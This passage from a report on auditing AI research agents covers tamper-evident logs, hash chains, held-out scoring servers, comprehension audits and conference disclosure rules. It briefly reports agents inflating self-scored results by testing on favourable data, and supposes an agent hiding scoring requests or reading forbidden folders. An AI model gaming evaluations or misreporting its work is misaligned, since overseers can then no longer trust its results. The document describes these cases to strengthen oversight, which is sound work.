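Agents can also inflate their results when they score themselves. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, whose agents did this by, for example, testing on a favourable part of the data. The researchers then had one separate agent score each result on held-out data and another check each claimed gain against the record of how the original agent had obtained it.

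K-Dense BYOK keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, decisions and observations, while the application logs each action as it happens. The agent has no tool that writes to the application's log, and the application only adds lines to it. Each line gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the action read or changed. It also includes a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one character does. If the agent redraws a figure after a notebook entry has cited it, the fingerprints no longer match and the application marks the citation as out of date.

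Watching an agent does not always reveal which action changed which file. When the agent runs a script, the application compares the folder before and after. It labels a link between an action and a file "observed" if the evidence is clear, "inferred" if a neighbouring action might have made the change, and "declared" if the agent's own report is the only evidence. An auditor can then give less weight to the weaker links.

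Even an append-only log needs protection from later editing. A hash chain does this by computing each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the function that computes fingerprints. Anyone who changes entry 40 also changes h₄₀ and every fingerprint after it. But someone who controls the whole file can recompute all of them, so an outside party has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. The auditor can then confirm that nobody has altered the existing entries since that copy was made, but not that the entries were true when they were written.

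A log can also miss steps. K-Dense BYOK's log does not record the software environment or fingerprint files larger than 512 megabytes, and it reconstructs the work of helper agents afterwards from the helpers' own records. Brueckner and colleagues disclose these gaps, and the application marks the steps affected by its size limits. Other gaps may not be visible in the log at all. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* was told not to read the folders of earlier runs, but nothing prevented it from reading them. A person might also start five fully logged runs and publish only the best.

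For held-out data, the most reliable fix is to keep the labels on a separate server that scores predictions and logs every request, as several of the studies described earlier did. An agent then cannot get a score without leaving a record. In the symbol-task example, the server's log would have shown all 100 scoring requests even if the agent had reported only one. The log would not show whether the agent had found a copy of the answers elsewhere.

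### Long, confidential and unread records

The 800 runs in AutoResearchEval contain about 73,000 tool calls, or 92 per run, and a patient person could read a run of that length. The median Kimi-K3 run in Into the Unknown had 4,409 recorded steps, which would take about 12 hours to read at ten seconds a step. Different tools count steps differently, but a person auditing runs this long needs an index or an AI auditor, and an AI auditor can raise false alarms.

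Some records can't be public because they contain patient data, unpublished ideas or trade secrets. A trail can often record which rows an agent read without copying their contents. A laboratory can also publish only the fingerprint of its log and later show the log itself to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then check that the log matches the fingerprint. Other readers have to trust the auditor, which is weaker assurance than checking the log themselves.

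The objection that nobody will read the records is harder to answer. Bodkin and colleagues studied code review in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with visible AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Fewer comments need not mean less careful reading, but the amount of code regular contributors submitted nearly tripled over the same period, so reviewers had much more to read.

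Auditors can check a random sample, plus any result that meets a trigger for re-evaluation, instead of reading everything. An unread trail is still useful if somebody later doubts a result, and nobody can record a run after it has finished.

### Questioning the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues designed the comprehension audits described earlier for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Auditors with access to the company's work choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They may choose it at random, for its importance, or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it carefully. They study the code, results and decision records before telling the team.

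The meeting follows at short notice, so the team has little time to cram. It resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors explain what they built, why they designed it that way, how it fails, and which anomalies they found. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Each important part must have at least one person who can explain it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know.

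The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, releases pause until the team has fixed the problem, and repeated fails can suspend the group's permission to release anything. Teams can appeal. The company keeps the minutes or recordings in a tamper-proof system. Bodkin and colleagues want no individual to suffer for a failed audit.

A fairly small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one is

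1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a rate of 5%, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Both figures assume that auditors recognise every failure in the work they audit. If they recognised only half, 17 audits at the 25% rate would give about a 90% chance.

An interview can reveal what a log lacks, such as the unrecorded reason for a decision. It can also expose a gap between what people believe their code does and what it does, as in the invented example of the ranking program. But the auditor needs the records to check the answers. A team with flawed work can also pass, like the engineer who dropped a benchmark run. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that no company has tried the procedure, that the grading rules are immature, and that few independent organisations have the expertise to carry it out.

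### What conferences ask for

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require full logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The leading machine-learning conferences have so far emphasized disclosure more. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for its 2027 conference requires authors to describe their use of AI in a dedicated section of the paper and to give some of the same information in the submission form. It lists common research tasks and specifies which require disclosure of AI use. ICLR also requires a human author to be accountable for the paper, even if a language model produced all of the research.

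The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* connects the conference's submission checklist to its rules on ethics and reproducibility. NeurIPS's 2025 policy did not require authors to declare AI use that was limited to writing, editing or formatting. NeurIPS (2026) had a stricter rule for position papers, which argue for a view. It required people to write substantially all of the text and limited AI to copy-editing and similar changes.

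These rules give reviewers useful information, but a disclosure is the authors' own account. A statement that an agent ran the experiments does not show whether it ran one or a hundred. Authors can volunteer more in appendices, which ICLR allows to be any length but does not require reviewers to read.
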